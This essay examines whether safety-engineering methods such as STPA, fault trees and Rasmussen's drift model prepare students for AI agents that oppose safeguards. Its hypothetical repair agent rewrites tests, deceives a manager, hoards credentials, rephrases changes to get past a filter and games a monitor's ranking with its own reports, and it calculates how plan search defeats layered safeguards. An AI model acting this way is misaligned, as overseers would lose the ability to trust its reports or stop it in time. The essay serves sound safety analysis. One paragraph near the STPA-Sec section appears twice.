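# Does safety-engineering teaching prepare students for AI agents that work against safeguards?

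## What do safety engineers and security engineers each learn to guard against?

Safety engineers try to keep aircraft, reactors, chemical plants and other dangerous systems from causing harm. Security engineers try to keep systems working when somebody attacks them. AI safety, the field that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, draws on both disciplines, and some of its teaching is based mainly on safety engineering. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, treats AI safety as part of safety engineering, takes general lessons from airplanes and nuclear power plants, and refers readers to Nancy Leveson's and Charles Perrow's books on accidents in complex technology.

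Critics object that safety engineers developed these methods for parts that fail, whereas an AI agent (a program that plans and acts toward a goal with little supervision) might look for ways around the safeguards. They argue that students who have learned to expect breakdowns will not expect deception. There is also a dispute about whether AI safety belongs to safety engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the idea that it does "The Engineering Conception". The paper grants that many technical fields within AI safety fit this conception, but objects that it excludes projects a broader definition would admit. Judging the critics' objection requires some vocabulary from both safety and security engineering.

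### Losses, hazards and accident models

Safety engineers begin with the losses they want to avoid. In a handbook for practitioners, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as involving something that a system's stakeholders value, such as a life, a vehicle, a mission or confidential data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, which engineers can do something about. Wind direction and the location of the nearest city also affect whether anybody dies, but the plant's designers control neither. A release is still a hazard even if the wind carries it harmlessly out to sea. "Brake failure", by their definition, is only a possible cause of a hazard, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground.

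How an engineer searches for causes depends on their accident model, a theory of how losses come about. An analyst who believes that accidents come from broken parts, for example, will look for broken parts.

The older methods rest on roughly that belief. In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst takes each component in turn and works out how it could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from the loss and traces back to the failures that could produce it, singly or in combination. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the underlying model, a chain of events, with a tank that explodes. Moisture corrodes and weakens the metal, the operating pressure ruptures it, and fragments injure people nearby. If accidents happen this way, engineers can prevent them by making components less likely to fail or by putting barriers between the events.

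The analyst can also assign a probability to each failure and combine these into a probability for the whole system. This requires failures to be random, meaning that a probability distribution describes them. Leveson and Thomas say flatly that software and humans do not meet this requirement. They also cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Leveson and Thomas concede that many factors contributed, so the episode is weak evidence against the method of calculation itself.

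The newer family belongs to system safety, the branch that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including people and organisations. Leveson defines it as "the management of hazards", from identifying them to controlling them through design and management (quoted in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, 2025). The standard argument for this approach is that accidents can happen even when nothing has broken. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, and its software was designed to shut down the descent engines as soon as they signalled a landing. Deploying the legs produced false signals, which the software treated as a touchdown, so it cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers had expected the sensor noise, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the lessons of past disasters to AI,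 makes the same general point that components can each meet their specifications and still produce an accident together.

The best-known systems method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller sends commands to a controlled process and receives feedback about what the process is doing. The controller chooses commands using a process model, which is its representation of the current situation. In Leveson and Thomas's main example, the controller operates an aircraft's wheel brakes. It uses wheel speeds to detect skidding, and the weight on the wheels to help determine whether the aircraft has landed. The flight crew are above it in the hierarchy and can switch it off.

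An STPA analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a hierarchy of control loops.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. Braking is a good command after landing and a dangerous one late in a takeoff, when there is too little runway left to stop.
4. Write scenarios that explain why an unsafe command might occur, or why a safe command might have no effect. A sensor may fail, feedback may arrive late, or the process model may be wrong.

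Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the scenarios the other methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson also developed the accident model that STPA is based on, and their handbook cites workshop presentations as evidence, so the claim warrants some caution, though the description of the loop does not depend on it.

### Threat models and the security mindset

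Security engineers start from a possible attacker. Their threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, and what they know and can do. This description can be wrong. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson surveyed how retail banking systems had failed and concluded that the designers' usual threat model was wrong. It centred on technical attacks such as code-breaking, while most of the frauds came from implementation errors and bad management.

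Threat modelling relies on the security mindset, a phrase that Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, did much to popularize. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding, instead of ants, a card to send off with an address. His friend was surprised that a company would post ants at all, but Schneier was more interested that it would post live ants to anyone he named. Similarly, when he learned of SmartWater, a liquid that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought it would be a better idea to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. In his view, engineers do not naturally think like this because their work is to make things function, whereas the security mindset involves thinking about how somebody could make them fail.

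Readers of the essay quickly disputed that last point in the comments. Fred P replied that good engineers think about failures all the time, including deliberate ones. Pat Cahalan drew a distinction that seems more accurate. He wrote that engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, such as too much sideways force on a building, a flood that changes the soil, or lightning on a power line, while security professionals study failures that somebody has designed. He added, in the engineers' favour, that natural failures are often far more likely than malicious ones.

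Writers usually explain this difference by contrasting Murphy's computer with Satan's. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe a network under an opponent's control as a machine that gives subtly and maliciously wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, compares the two: Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, suffers random errors and mistakes, while Satan's computer contains an intelligent and malicious adversary who keeps trying new ways to subvert it.

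*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) illustrates the difference between safety and security with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. She also sends a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob receives some message *m′*, computes CRC(*m′*), and compares the result with *S*. If noise has garbled the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But suppose Eve controls the line and replaces *m* with her own message. She can compute the new message's checksum and send that too, so Bob's check passes. The checksum has worked as designed, but it is designed to detect only accidental errors. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which Eve cannot compute without the secret key *k* that only Alice and Bob hold.

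Banks have learned the same lesson. Anderson and Needham describe a British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its central computers were busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, so that a machine could check the PIN by itself. Nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number beside it. A criminal with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. He then taught others to do the same. A scratch or a stray magnetic field would hardly ever change one valid account number to another and leave everything else intact, but a thief can make that change deliberately whenever he wants.

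Still, the two disciplines overlap more than the images suggest. Anderson and Needham hoped that experience with Satan's computer would help people program Murphy's, especially when building fault-tolerant systems. Archives of IT's *Professor Ross Anderson Full Interview Transcript* (2024) sums up his career as building systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, errors or mischance", which includes the accidental failures that safety engineers guard against. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) counts resistance to malicious attack among the goals that AI safety shares with traditional safety engineering. Research on AI agents still rarely combines the two disciplines. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how researchers validate such agents, sorted 61 safety papers and found 23 on functional safety, 29 on adversarial security and only 9 that contributed to both.

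### When the opponent is part of the system

The adversary in most of this literature is an outsider. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists safety "with respect to adversaries" as one kind of safety and gives the example of resilience to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that mislead a neural network. *Beyond Component Testing* emphasizes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent will read and obey. In both cases the AI system is the attacker's target or tool. The critics of safety-engineering courses are instead concerned with AI systems that cause the trouble themselves.

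Four terms describe what such a system might do. To illustrate each one, suppose a company lets an AI agent repair faults in its software. Automatic tests check every repair, a filter blocks changes to the payment records, and a manager approves what goes live.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The agent cannot repair the fault, so it rewrites the tests until they pass. Deception means giving overseers a false belief because it serves the system's goal. The agent tells the manager that the repair works, since an honest report would lead her to reject it. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or influence because they help with many goals. The agent collects administrator passwords that it does not need for this job but that would make almost any later job easier.

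Adversarial optimization is a search, by a person or a machine, for actions that reach a goal despite the safeguards. The agent needs to alter a payment record, the filter blocks the change, and the agent tries different wordings until one gets through. This requires no malice and little intelligence. A crude program that tried ten thousand variants and kept whatever worked would do the same. In either case, the filter's designer faces something that keeps trying after each refusal, as Eve would.

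These ideas do appear in AI safety textbooks. The same textbook that places AI safety within safety engineering has a chapter, *Single Agent Safety*, that mentions deception as an unintended behaviour that may be hard to prevent. The chapter's reading list includes Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI.

### The criticism in numbered form

No single text seems to make the whole argument against safety-engineering courses, so it has to be put together from several authors, some of whom would probably not endorse it. *ai safety mindset*, a 2017 article, contributes the claim that work on AI safety calls for something close to the security mindset. Another part comes from *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by an AI safety researcher who used to work alongside engineers of spacecraft instruments and missile guidance. Such engineers know exactly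 what a device must do in every situation that matters. Nobody could write a specification like that for an artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability in every area, that was running a company. If developers gave it a long list of prohibitions instead, the essay argues, it would find the loopholes.

The essay only partly supports the critics, however. It includes adversaries among the conditions that high-reliability engineers already design for, treats those engineers' rigour as something AI developers will need, and does not discuss teaching. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, which does discuss teaching, reviews a course that Hendrycks created. The reviewer, an engineer with some experience of safety in the oil and gas industry, found the course's framework especially valuable.

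Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. The methods of safety engineering assume that no part of a system works against the safeguards.
2. Capable AI agents may work against the safeguards.
3. Courses built on these methods do not make up the difference.
4. So the students of these courses are unprepared for such agents.

The claim about methods depends on whether system safety really assumes components without goals, and on what changes when a hazard can search for gaps in the safeguards. Leveson and Thomas give some reason to doubt that system safety assumes this. They warn that a diagram of control loops "does not assume obedience", since a controller may give an order that nobody follows. The open question is how far this falls short of a component that disobeys strategically. The claim about AI agents is empirical and can be tested against their recorded behaviour. Testing the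 claim about courses requires checking what existing courses cover about agents that deceive or seek power, and whether security engineering already teaches how to deal with an intelligent opponent, since a course could borrow that material.

The conclusion does not follow from the other three claims alone, so it needs its own evidence. Students may learn adversarial thinking, the skill of predicting what a strategic opponent will do and planning for it, in a security class or on the job. They may also attend a lecture on deception without getting better at anticipating it. We need research on learning, rather than syllabi, to find out whether students lack this skill and whether a course can teach it.

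## Does system safety assume components without goals?

The critics claim that safety engineers' methods rest on the assumption that no part of a system works against the safeguards. Official definitions seem to support them. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard usually called MIL-STD-882E, defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in "unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, damage to or loss of equipment or property", or in damage to the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to such an event, if the event is unplanned. A saboteur who blows up a fuel depot plans the explosion and intends the damage, so the depot's safety engineers could reasonably conclude that guarding against him is someone else's responsibility.

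Other definitions in the standard are broader. The Department defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, and does not mention intent. It also counts personnel as part of a system, along with hardware and software, so the systems that engineers analyse include people with their own purposes. The standard's wording excludes deliberate harm but not components that have goals.

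Even the exclusion of deliberate harm is hard to apply to an AI agent. Suppose the software-repair agent from the previous section deletes a customer database because the deletion makes a failing test pass. The company would call the loss unintentional, since nobody there intended it. But the agent chose the deletion and might well choose it again in the same circumstances. Whether this counts as a mishap depends on whose intentions matter, and there was little reason to settle that question when the standard was written in 2012.

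The Department amended the standard in September 2023, and the amended edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the main addition was civilian harm, meaning civilian casualties and damage from military operations. The Department wanted system safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. This brings the standard a little closer to covering deliberate action, since crews fire missiles on purpose. But the harm to civilians is still a side effect, and none of the changes Hales lists alters the definition of a mishap.

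### What the older methods take for granted

Engineers who follow the standard rate each hazard by severity, in four categories from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, in six levels from frequent to eliminated. Where engineers have representative data on how often a hazard occurs, the Department of Defense generally prefers those data to verbal judgement.

Relying on past failure frequencies is sensible for a valve, which behaves the same however engineers have rated it, but less so for anything that changes its behaviour when the safeguards change, because the old frequency no longer applies. There may also be no past frequency to use. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered estimating the probability that an AI company loses control of its own agents, but gave up. They point out that analysts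 of loss of control have no agreed list of steps, no catastrophic case on record, and only immature tests of how models are inclined to behave, whereas analysts of cyberattacks have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of intelligence about attackers.

The standard also ranks ways to deal with a hazard, and this ranking depends much less on assuming that causes are innocent. Engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard through the choice of design. If they cannot, they should alter the design to reduce the risk, then add protective devices, then warning devices, and only then rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The Department adds that no amount of training or warning can move a hazard to the "eliminated" level.

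The ranking is useful for the software-repair agent whatever the agent is trying to do. A company that gives the agent no route to the payment records has eliminated a hazard. A company that lets the agent reach them through a filter has added a protective device, and one that only tells it to leave the records alone has done the equivalent of putting up a warning sign. A student who understands this ranking would distrust the instruction as a safeguard, even if they had never heard of deceptive AI.

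Fault trees and failure mode analysis are more vulnerable to the criticism that they assume components without goals. Carlucci and colleagues, relying partly on an earlier review of risk assessment techniques, rejected both for their study because they considered them poorly suited to dangers that arise between components. Fault trees also assume that an identifiable event sets off the loss, but there may be none when a company loses control gradually. Carlucci and colleagues also decided against the hazard and operability study, in which a team examines each section of a process for departures from the designers' intent. They say this method presupposes clear design intent "rather than adversarial dynamics".

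A fault tree records only which events combine to produce which others, so it works equally well for accidents and for sabotage. In a fault tree for the repair agent, the top event might be "a harmful repair goes live", which happens only if the tests pass the repair, the filter lets it through, and the manager approves it. Under the first of these conditions, an analyst can write "the agent rewrote the tests" just as well as "the tests were too weak".

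The trouble comes from the questions that analysts usually ask to fill in the diagram. An analyst asks how the tests might fail, then how the filter might fail, then how the manager might make a mistake, as if these were three separate matters. For an agent that is trying to get the repair live, they are one matter, since it has the same reason to get past all three. (Engineers who multiply the three probabilities together make a further mistake, which belongs to the arithmetic of independent safeguards.)

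Failure mode analysis has a different weakness. An analyst who works through a list of ways components stop working may never consider an agent that rewrites the tests, because that agent has acted effectively rather than broken down.

### People who drift towards the edge

The systems tradition developed partly because analysts could not explain accidents by looking only at parts. Jens Rasmussen, of Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous industrial plants. When he and his colleagues compared their results with accident records, they found that they also had to study the operators, then the managers who set the operators' conditions, and finally the legislators who tried to influence the managers. The resulting theory of accidents, presented in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), includes many components with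 goals.

Rasmussen pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company goes out of business. Beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third, the work is no longer done acceptably, so accidents become possible. Managers push activity away from economic failure and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the third boundary. Workers also vary their methods from day to day as local conditions change, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. This variation gives them many chances to find easier methods, and so the work drifts. An accident may follow if somebody crosses the third boundary at a point where there is no way back.

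Extra layers of protection can conceal the drift. In a plant with several redundant defences, a worker who violates one sees no bad effect because the others still work, and nobody else may notice either. How close he is to an accident then depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defences, which he cannot see. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences are likely to degenerate over time where pressure to cut costs dominates.

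Rasmussen's main illustration is the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Equipment added by a shipyard, overloaded trucks and too many passengers all affected the ship's stability. Operations managers had also transferred the ship to a port with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure, and the docking procedure changed. Rasmussen describes these decision makers as each trying to be cost-effective locally, at different times and in different parts of the company, with none able to see the whole situation. He finds the same migration under competitive pressure in the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl.

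Rasmussen and his colleagues often found that an attempt to make a system safer lost its effect because people adapted to it in ways nobody had predicted. One of his examples is anti-lock brakes, where drivers naturally respond to the wider safety margin by using it up.

Rasmussen's theory is strong counter-evidence to the simplest version of the criticism. The people in it pursue goals, search for better ways to reach them, adjust to new safeguards and gradually weaken old ones. A student who has understood the theory should not expect the components of a system to stay passively behind its barriers, and should be suspicious of any safeguard that slows somebody down.

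### Having goals and optimizing against safeguards

A tired ferry crew is still very different from an agent that searches a filter for weaknesses. The workers Rasmussen describes damage safeguards as a side effect of trying to finish the job cheaply and without too much effort, and they would be horrified if the ship sank.

The difference is clearest in the remedy Rasmussen considers most promising, which is to identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to the people doing the work, and give those people opportunities to learn to cope near them. This should work for ferry crews, who will use the information to stay away from danger. But if an agent can reach its goal only by changing something the filter protects, showing it exactly where the filter's coverage ends would help it get past the filter.

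Rasmussen's advice on feedback has a similar limit. He warns that no control system performs better than its "measuring channel", and asks whether decision makers have information about the actual state of affairs and can compare it with their objectives. An analyst who expected opposition would also ask who produces the readings and what that person or machine gains if the readings are wrong.

Drift and opposition can overlap. A machine operator who wedges a safety gate open to save time has found a way to reach his goal despite a safeguard, which is a small case of adversarial optimization as defined earlier. He may even close the gate when an inspector visits. Rasmussen writes that when operators break formal rules, their violations often look quite rational given their workload. But he does not model a component that keeps searching for gaps after each one is closed and takes account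 of what its overseers can see.

The critics' claim about methods contains two easily confused assumptions. The first is that components have no goals, which the systems tradition plainly does not assume. The second is that no component optimizes against the safeguards, which Rasmussen's model mostly does assume, though it allows for mild cases.

### Can engineers ignore intent?

The second assumption would be harmless if, as defenders of system safety argue, a loss is equally bad whatever the intent behind it. A release of radioactive material from a nuclear power plant, for example, is just as bad if a pump fails as if a saboteur disables the pump. Investigators may never learn what somebody intended, and engineers have little influence over who attacks a plant but a great deal over its design. Defenders therefore conclude that engineers should first decide which losses are unacceptable,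 constrain the system so that it cannot reach the states that lead to them, and study possible attackers later.

The argument is also about efficiency. Possible attackers are numerous and keep changing, whereas the weaknesses they could exploit are probably fewer. Removing a weakness protects the system from every attacker who would have used it, including those nobody thought of, such as an insider with legitimate access. An engineer who starts from a list of attackers may omit one that matters, or may prepare for the most sophisticated opponent and overlook an error in the requirements that a less skilled one could use.

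Suppose, for example, that an air-defence operator mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one and orders a missile launch. He may have lost a signal, or an enemy may have fed him a false one. A rule requiring him to confirm the aircraft's identity through a second, independent source would help in both cases.

STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, is based on this reasoning. Its steps are nearly the same as STPA's. For the software-repair agent, they would be as follows.

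1. The analysts name the losses and the system states that could lead to them. One loss is corrupted payment records. The corresponding hazard, which security engineers would call a vulnerability, is that a change can reach the records without an independent check.
2. They draw the control loops. The manager approves or rejects what the agent submits, and the agent changes the code. Test results and the agent's own reports come back up.
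3. They ask how each command could be unsafe or insecure. Giving it may be dangerous, and so may withholding it. It may come too early, too late or out of order, or it may stop too soon or go on too long. Approval, for instance, is unsafe when the repair alters a payment record.
4. They write scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could come about, and here they add deliberate causes to the accidental ones. The manager may approve a harmful repair because the tests were badly written, or because the agent rewrote them.

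The method differs from ordinary STPA only in the last step, which is open to objection because it requires the analyst to include deliberate causes without specifying which ones. She still has to work out who would act, what they know, what they can reach, and what they would try after a first attempt failed. For accidental causes, she has a reasonable procedure, which is to go round the loop and check at each point whether a signal might be missing, late or wrong. She can find many of the places where an opponent could interfere in the same way. But an opponent can also combine several small interferences or wait until one of the defences is down, and an analyst who isn't used to thinking this way may write down one obvious attack and move on.

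The reply therefore gives engineers a good order of work, but no guidance on the hardest part of the last step.

 It gives engineers a good order of work, and leaves the hardest part of the last step to their imagination.

### Three systems methods and one coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues provide the most direct test of how far these methods apply. They modelled a typical AI company whose engineers use a coding agent internally. They chose this setting because such an agent can write to the company's codebase and perhaps to the systems that train and evaluate it. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed a fair number of safeguards, including automated monitoring, restricted execution environments and human review of code. The model is based on companies' public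 documents and on legislation, and does not describe any particular company.

The first method was STECA, or Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, which engineers use to check an early design for missing pieces. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to the safety frameworks that AI companies publish and recorded about 50 items to resolve. Four tasks, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a model, had no named person or team responsible for them. One official could permit temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody was named as having the authority to scale deployment back. The researchers stress that companies may have filled these roles without saying so.

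The second was STPA, in which the agent is a controller below the safety team and the software engineer and issues its own commands. The method can therefore readily represent a component that makes decisions. The researchers listed several ways the agent's commands could be unsafe, such as writing code with a backdoor, running commands beyond its assigned task, or continuing to write code after an engineer has told it to stop.

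They also used a more structured way of generating scenarios, which John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the STPA handbook, had developed. It sorts them into four classes:

- the controller has correct feedback but makes the wrong choice;
- the controller acts on feedback that is delayed, corrupted or wrong;
- the controller gives the right command, but it does not get through;
- the command arrives, but the controlled process does not respond as expected.

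This partly repairs the weakness in STPA-Sec, because an analyst who covers all four classes is less likely to miss a whole part of the loop. Several of the resulting scenarios would fit in a text on deceptive AI. In one, the source of the feedback fabricates its signals. In another, a process detects that somebody is shutting it down and acts before the shutdown finishes. In a third, a shutdown depends on the cooperation of the process it is meant to end.

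That is evidence against the critics, but it is weaker because a language model generated the roughly 250 candidate scenarios and a second instance of the model grouped them into about 30 general types. The researchers reviewed the output, but this does not show that a student working through the method alone would have thought of a fabricated signal.

The researchers also matched causes to the agent's own unsafe commands. For code that contains a backdoor, the only general cause they list is excessive trust based on past performance. For commands beyond the assigned task, they list a misunderstanding of the task's scope and information taken from the wrong context. They include a process that finds its way around a restriction, but they connect it with cases where somebody tightened permissions unnecessarily or the agent failed to run a command it needed. Throughout, they treat the agent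 as a decision maker that makes mistakes. No entry describes the agent writing a backdoor because the backdoor would be useful to it, although the form of the analysis would have allowed such an entry.

The third method, FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method), is closest to Rasmussen. Its users look for harm that arises when ordinary variations in people's work combine, without anything having failed. Carlucci and colleagues found four such patterns:

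- Safeguards weaken together. Staff accumulate exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the volume of code grows.
- The company upgrades the model overnight, but its monitors are still calibrated to the old one.
- The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually fill the codebase, until reviewers are judging its work against standards that it helped to write.
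- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

None of these requires the agent to want anything. The researchers acknowledge that FRAM assumes variation in work comes from everyone and everything involved trying to do a good job in difficult circumstances, "not from deliberate optimisation against the controls". An agent that strategically adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would, they write, violate this assumption.

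An analyst could still use the patterns to look for ways an agent might work against safeguards. If staff remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, an agent that avoids triggering them will eventually face fewer rules. If reviewers rely on the agent's explanation, the agent can benefit from writing a misleading one. In both cases the analyst can correctly locate the weak point with FRAM, but she has to consider for herself that an agent might exploit it.

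Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that, without operational data, they could not confirm that any of these hazards occurs in practice, and they expect that other analysts would have drawn the system differently. They argue that the methods reveal problems in the organisation that tests of the model alone would miss. That seems right, and it is a good reason to teach system safety, but it does not show that students would be ready for an agent that opposes them.

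### When the controlled process can influence its controllers

In system safety diagrams, commands go down from regulators to companies to managers to machines, and feedback goes back up. An aircraft's brakes can send their controller a false wheel speed, but they cannot persuade the airline to cut its maintenance budget or lobby the aviation authority.

An AI agent might be able to act on any level above it. It could tamper with the logs that its operators read or mislead the staff who supervise it. More capable systems could influence legislation through propaganda and lobbying. Even the ordinary use of AI for research could weaken oversight, since a company that needs fewer human researchers also has fewer people who might object or blow the whistle. Some who recommend Leveson's approach for AI emphasise this point themselves, and conclude that controlling AI can become a security engineering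 problem, in which a breach at one level makes the next easier.

The diagrams remain useful for this purpose because they show which levels exist and what each one depends on. Carlucci and colleagues include one version of the problem among their hazards, in which the system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria, the monitoring tools or the training data. To address this, they say people must establish and maintain all three independently of that system.

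Some kinds of influence are harder to classify. A regulator who has yielded to lobbying may have accurate information and full legal authority but decide differently from before. In Thomas's scheme, this would be a wrong choice made with correct feedback. An analyst who looked only at the regulator would probably blame poor judgement or bad incentives. To find the real cause, she would have to trace the decision back down the hierarchy to the system the regulator was supposed to control.

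### A stop command that comes too late

In their STPA analysis, Carlucci and colleagues include among the unsafe commands a stop order from the safety team that reaches the agent after it has already produced something harmful. The order can be late for an innocent reason or a strategic one, and we can use an invented timetable to compare the two.

Suppose an agent starts work at minute 0. A monitor flags the session, and a reviewer sees the alert at minute 30. She recognises the danger immediately, but company rules require a senior manager's approval to stop an agent, and the manager takes 25 minutes to reply. At minute 40, the agent submits a harmful change, which goes live at once. The stop order goes out at minute 55, 15 minutes too late to prevent it.

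An analyst using STPA can handle this case without difficulty. She starts from the late command, traces the control loop, and finds that the feedback was accurate and the reviewer's judgement sound, but the decision procedure was too slow. Carlucci and colleagues call this cause procedural delay. They also trace late stop orders to alerts delayed or lost on the way, important signals buried among routine ones, and automated systems that pick up the harmful output before the order arrives. The resulting constraint is that oversight must work faster than the agent, or the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output.

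The company in the example lets the reviewer stop an agent on her own authority and holds every change for 20 minutes before it goes live. If the same events happened again, the stop order would go out at minute 30, and the change would not go live until minute 60. A reviewer who acts alone will sometimes stop an agent that is working normally, and Carlucci and colleagues warn that false alarms can erode trust in later orders. But the fix works, and the company can test it by running drills and timing the response.

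Now suppose that the agent has a goal that a stop order would block, and that the monitor ranks sessions partly by the agent's own reports. The reports make the work look routine, so the session goes to the bottom of the queue and the reviewer doesn't see it until minute 70. Everyone has followed the improved procedure without delay, and she stops the agent at once, but the change went live ten minutes earlier.

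The analyst can find this cause too. The reviewer acted late because misleading feedback gave her a false picture of what the agent was doing. Carlucci and colleagues connect misleading feedback with stop orders that never come, not with late ones, but the extension is small because a late order is missing until it arrives. The resulting constraint is that the safety team must not depend on information that the agent produces or controls. The company might keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter, and have people examine some sessions regardless of their ranking.

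STPA therefore yields a cause and a remedy in both cases, which is more than the critics' claim would suggest. But the company can learn less from testing the second remedy than the first. The manager's 25-minute delay did not depend on what the agent was doing, so a drill with a harmless agent would have revealed it. In the second case, the delay depends on the agent's reports, so drills with harmless agents could show fast responses even if responses stayed slow in the sessions where speed mattered.

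A different constraint would have done better in both cases. If a person had to clear every change before it went live, neither the manager's slowness nor the low ranking would have been enough to let the harmful change through. This supports the defenders' advice to constrain the system first. The protection would still depend on what the reviewer checked, and if she relied on the agent's own explanation, the agent could shape that feedback too. To judge the constraint, the analyst would have to ask which of the remaining signals the agent can influence, and ask again after every repair. The analyst's STPA diagram lists those signals, but she would not learn from the method to expect that the agent will examine them too.

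## What changes when a hazard can search for gaps in the safeguards?

To decide how much protection is enough, engineers multiply the miss rates of separate safeguards, infer a failure rate from a run of successful tests, and spend a limited budget on whatever has gone wrong most often. Each of these methods can fail against an agent that examines its overseers' signals, but only under certain conditions. The worked examples below use invented numbers and are not estimates of how real agents behave.

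### Three safeguards and a million plans

Suppose the company with the software-repair agent relies on its tests, its filter and its manager, and each misses 1% of harmful plans. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so a plan that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other plan to get past the rest. The chance that a random harmful plan passes all three is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. This is excellent protection if harmful plans arise only by accident.

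Now let the agent examine plans before it submits one. Perhaps it can read the tests and the filter's rules, and has seen enough of the manager's decisions to predict them. Any single plan fails with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, so the chance that at least one of *N* plans would pass is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^*N*.

With 10,000 plans, the chance that at least one gets past every safeguard is about 1%, and with a million it is 63%. The safeguards are no worse than before, and engineers who measured them on random plans would still find that each missed 1%. But the agent now submits a plan it already expects to pass instead of a random one.

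This works only if the agent can predict very accurately which plans will pass the safeguards. Suppose it recognises every plan that would pass, but also wrongly approves one in a thousand of those that would fail. Out of a million plans it approves about 1,001, and on average only one of these works. If it submits one of them, its chance of success is about 0.1%, which is a thousand times better than with a random plan but far below 63%.

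An agent that has to try its plans on the live system is even worse off, provided somebody notices the failures. Each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the company stops the agent at the first failure it notices. If the company notices only one failed attempt in a hundred, the agent gets about a hundred tries, and its chance of succeeding before it is caught rises to about one in 10,000. If nobody reads the filter's log of rejected changes, the agent can keep trying until one passes. An engineer who thinks of the filter only as a barrier against accidents could easily neglect that log.

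The result also depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. If the same 1% of plans gets past all three, the agent needs to examine only about 100 plans on average to find one that works.

| Plans examined in advance | Chance that at least one passes independent safeguards | Chance that at least one passes safeguards with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 63% |
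| 10,000 | 1% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

Even independent safeguards are much weaker if the agent can work on them one at a time. Suppose the tests check only the code, the filter checks only the wording of the change, and the manager checks only the explanation. The agent can then search separately for code that passes the tests, wording that passes the filter, and an explanation that satisfies the manager. It needs to try about 100 variants of each, or 300 in all, instead of a million complete plans.

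### Failures that coincide without an opponent

Long before anyone worried about AI agents, engineers had reason to doubt that failures are independent. In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, a majority should almost never be wrong at the same time.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. (Leveson later co-wrote the STPA handbook.) They gave students at two universities a specification for a simple anti-missile program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Working separately, the students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program first had to pass 200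 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail on the same test about 126 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

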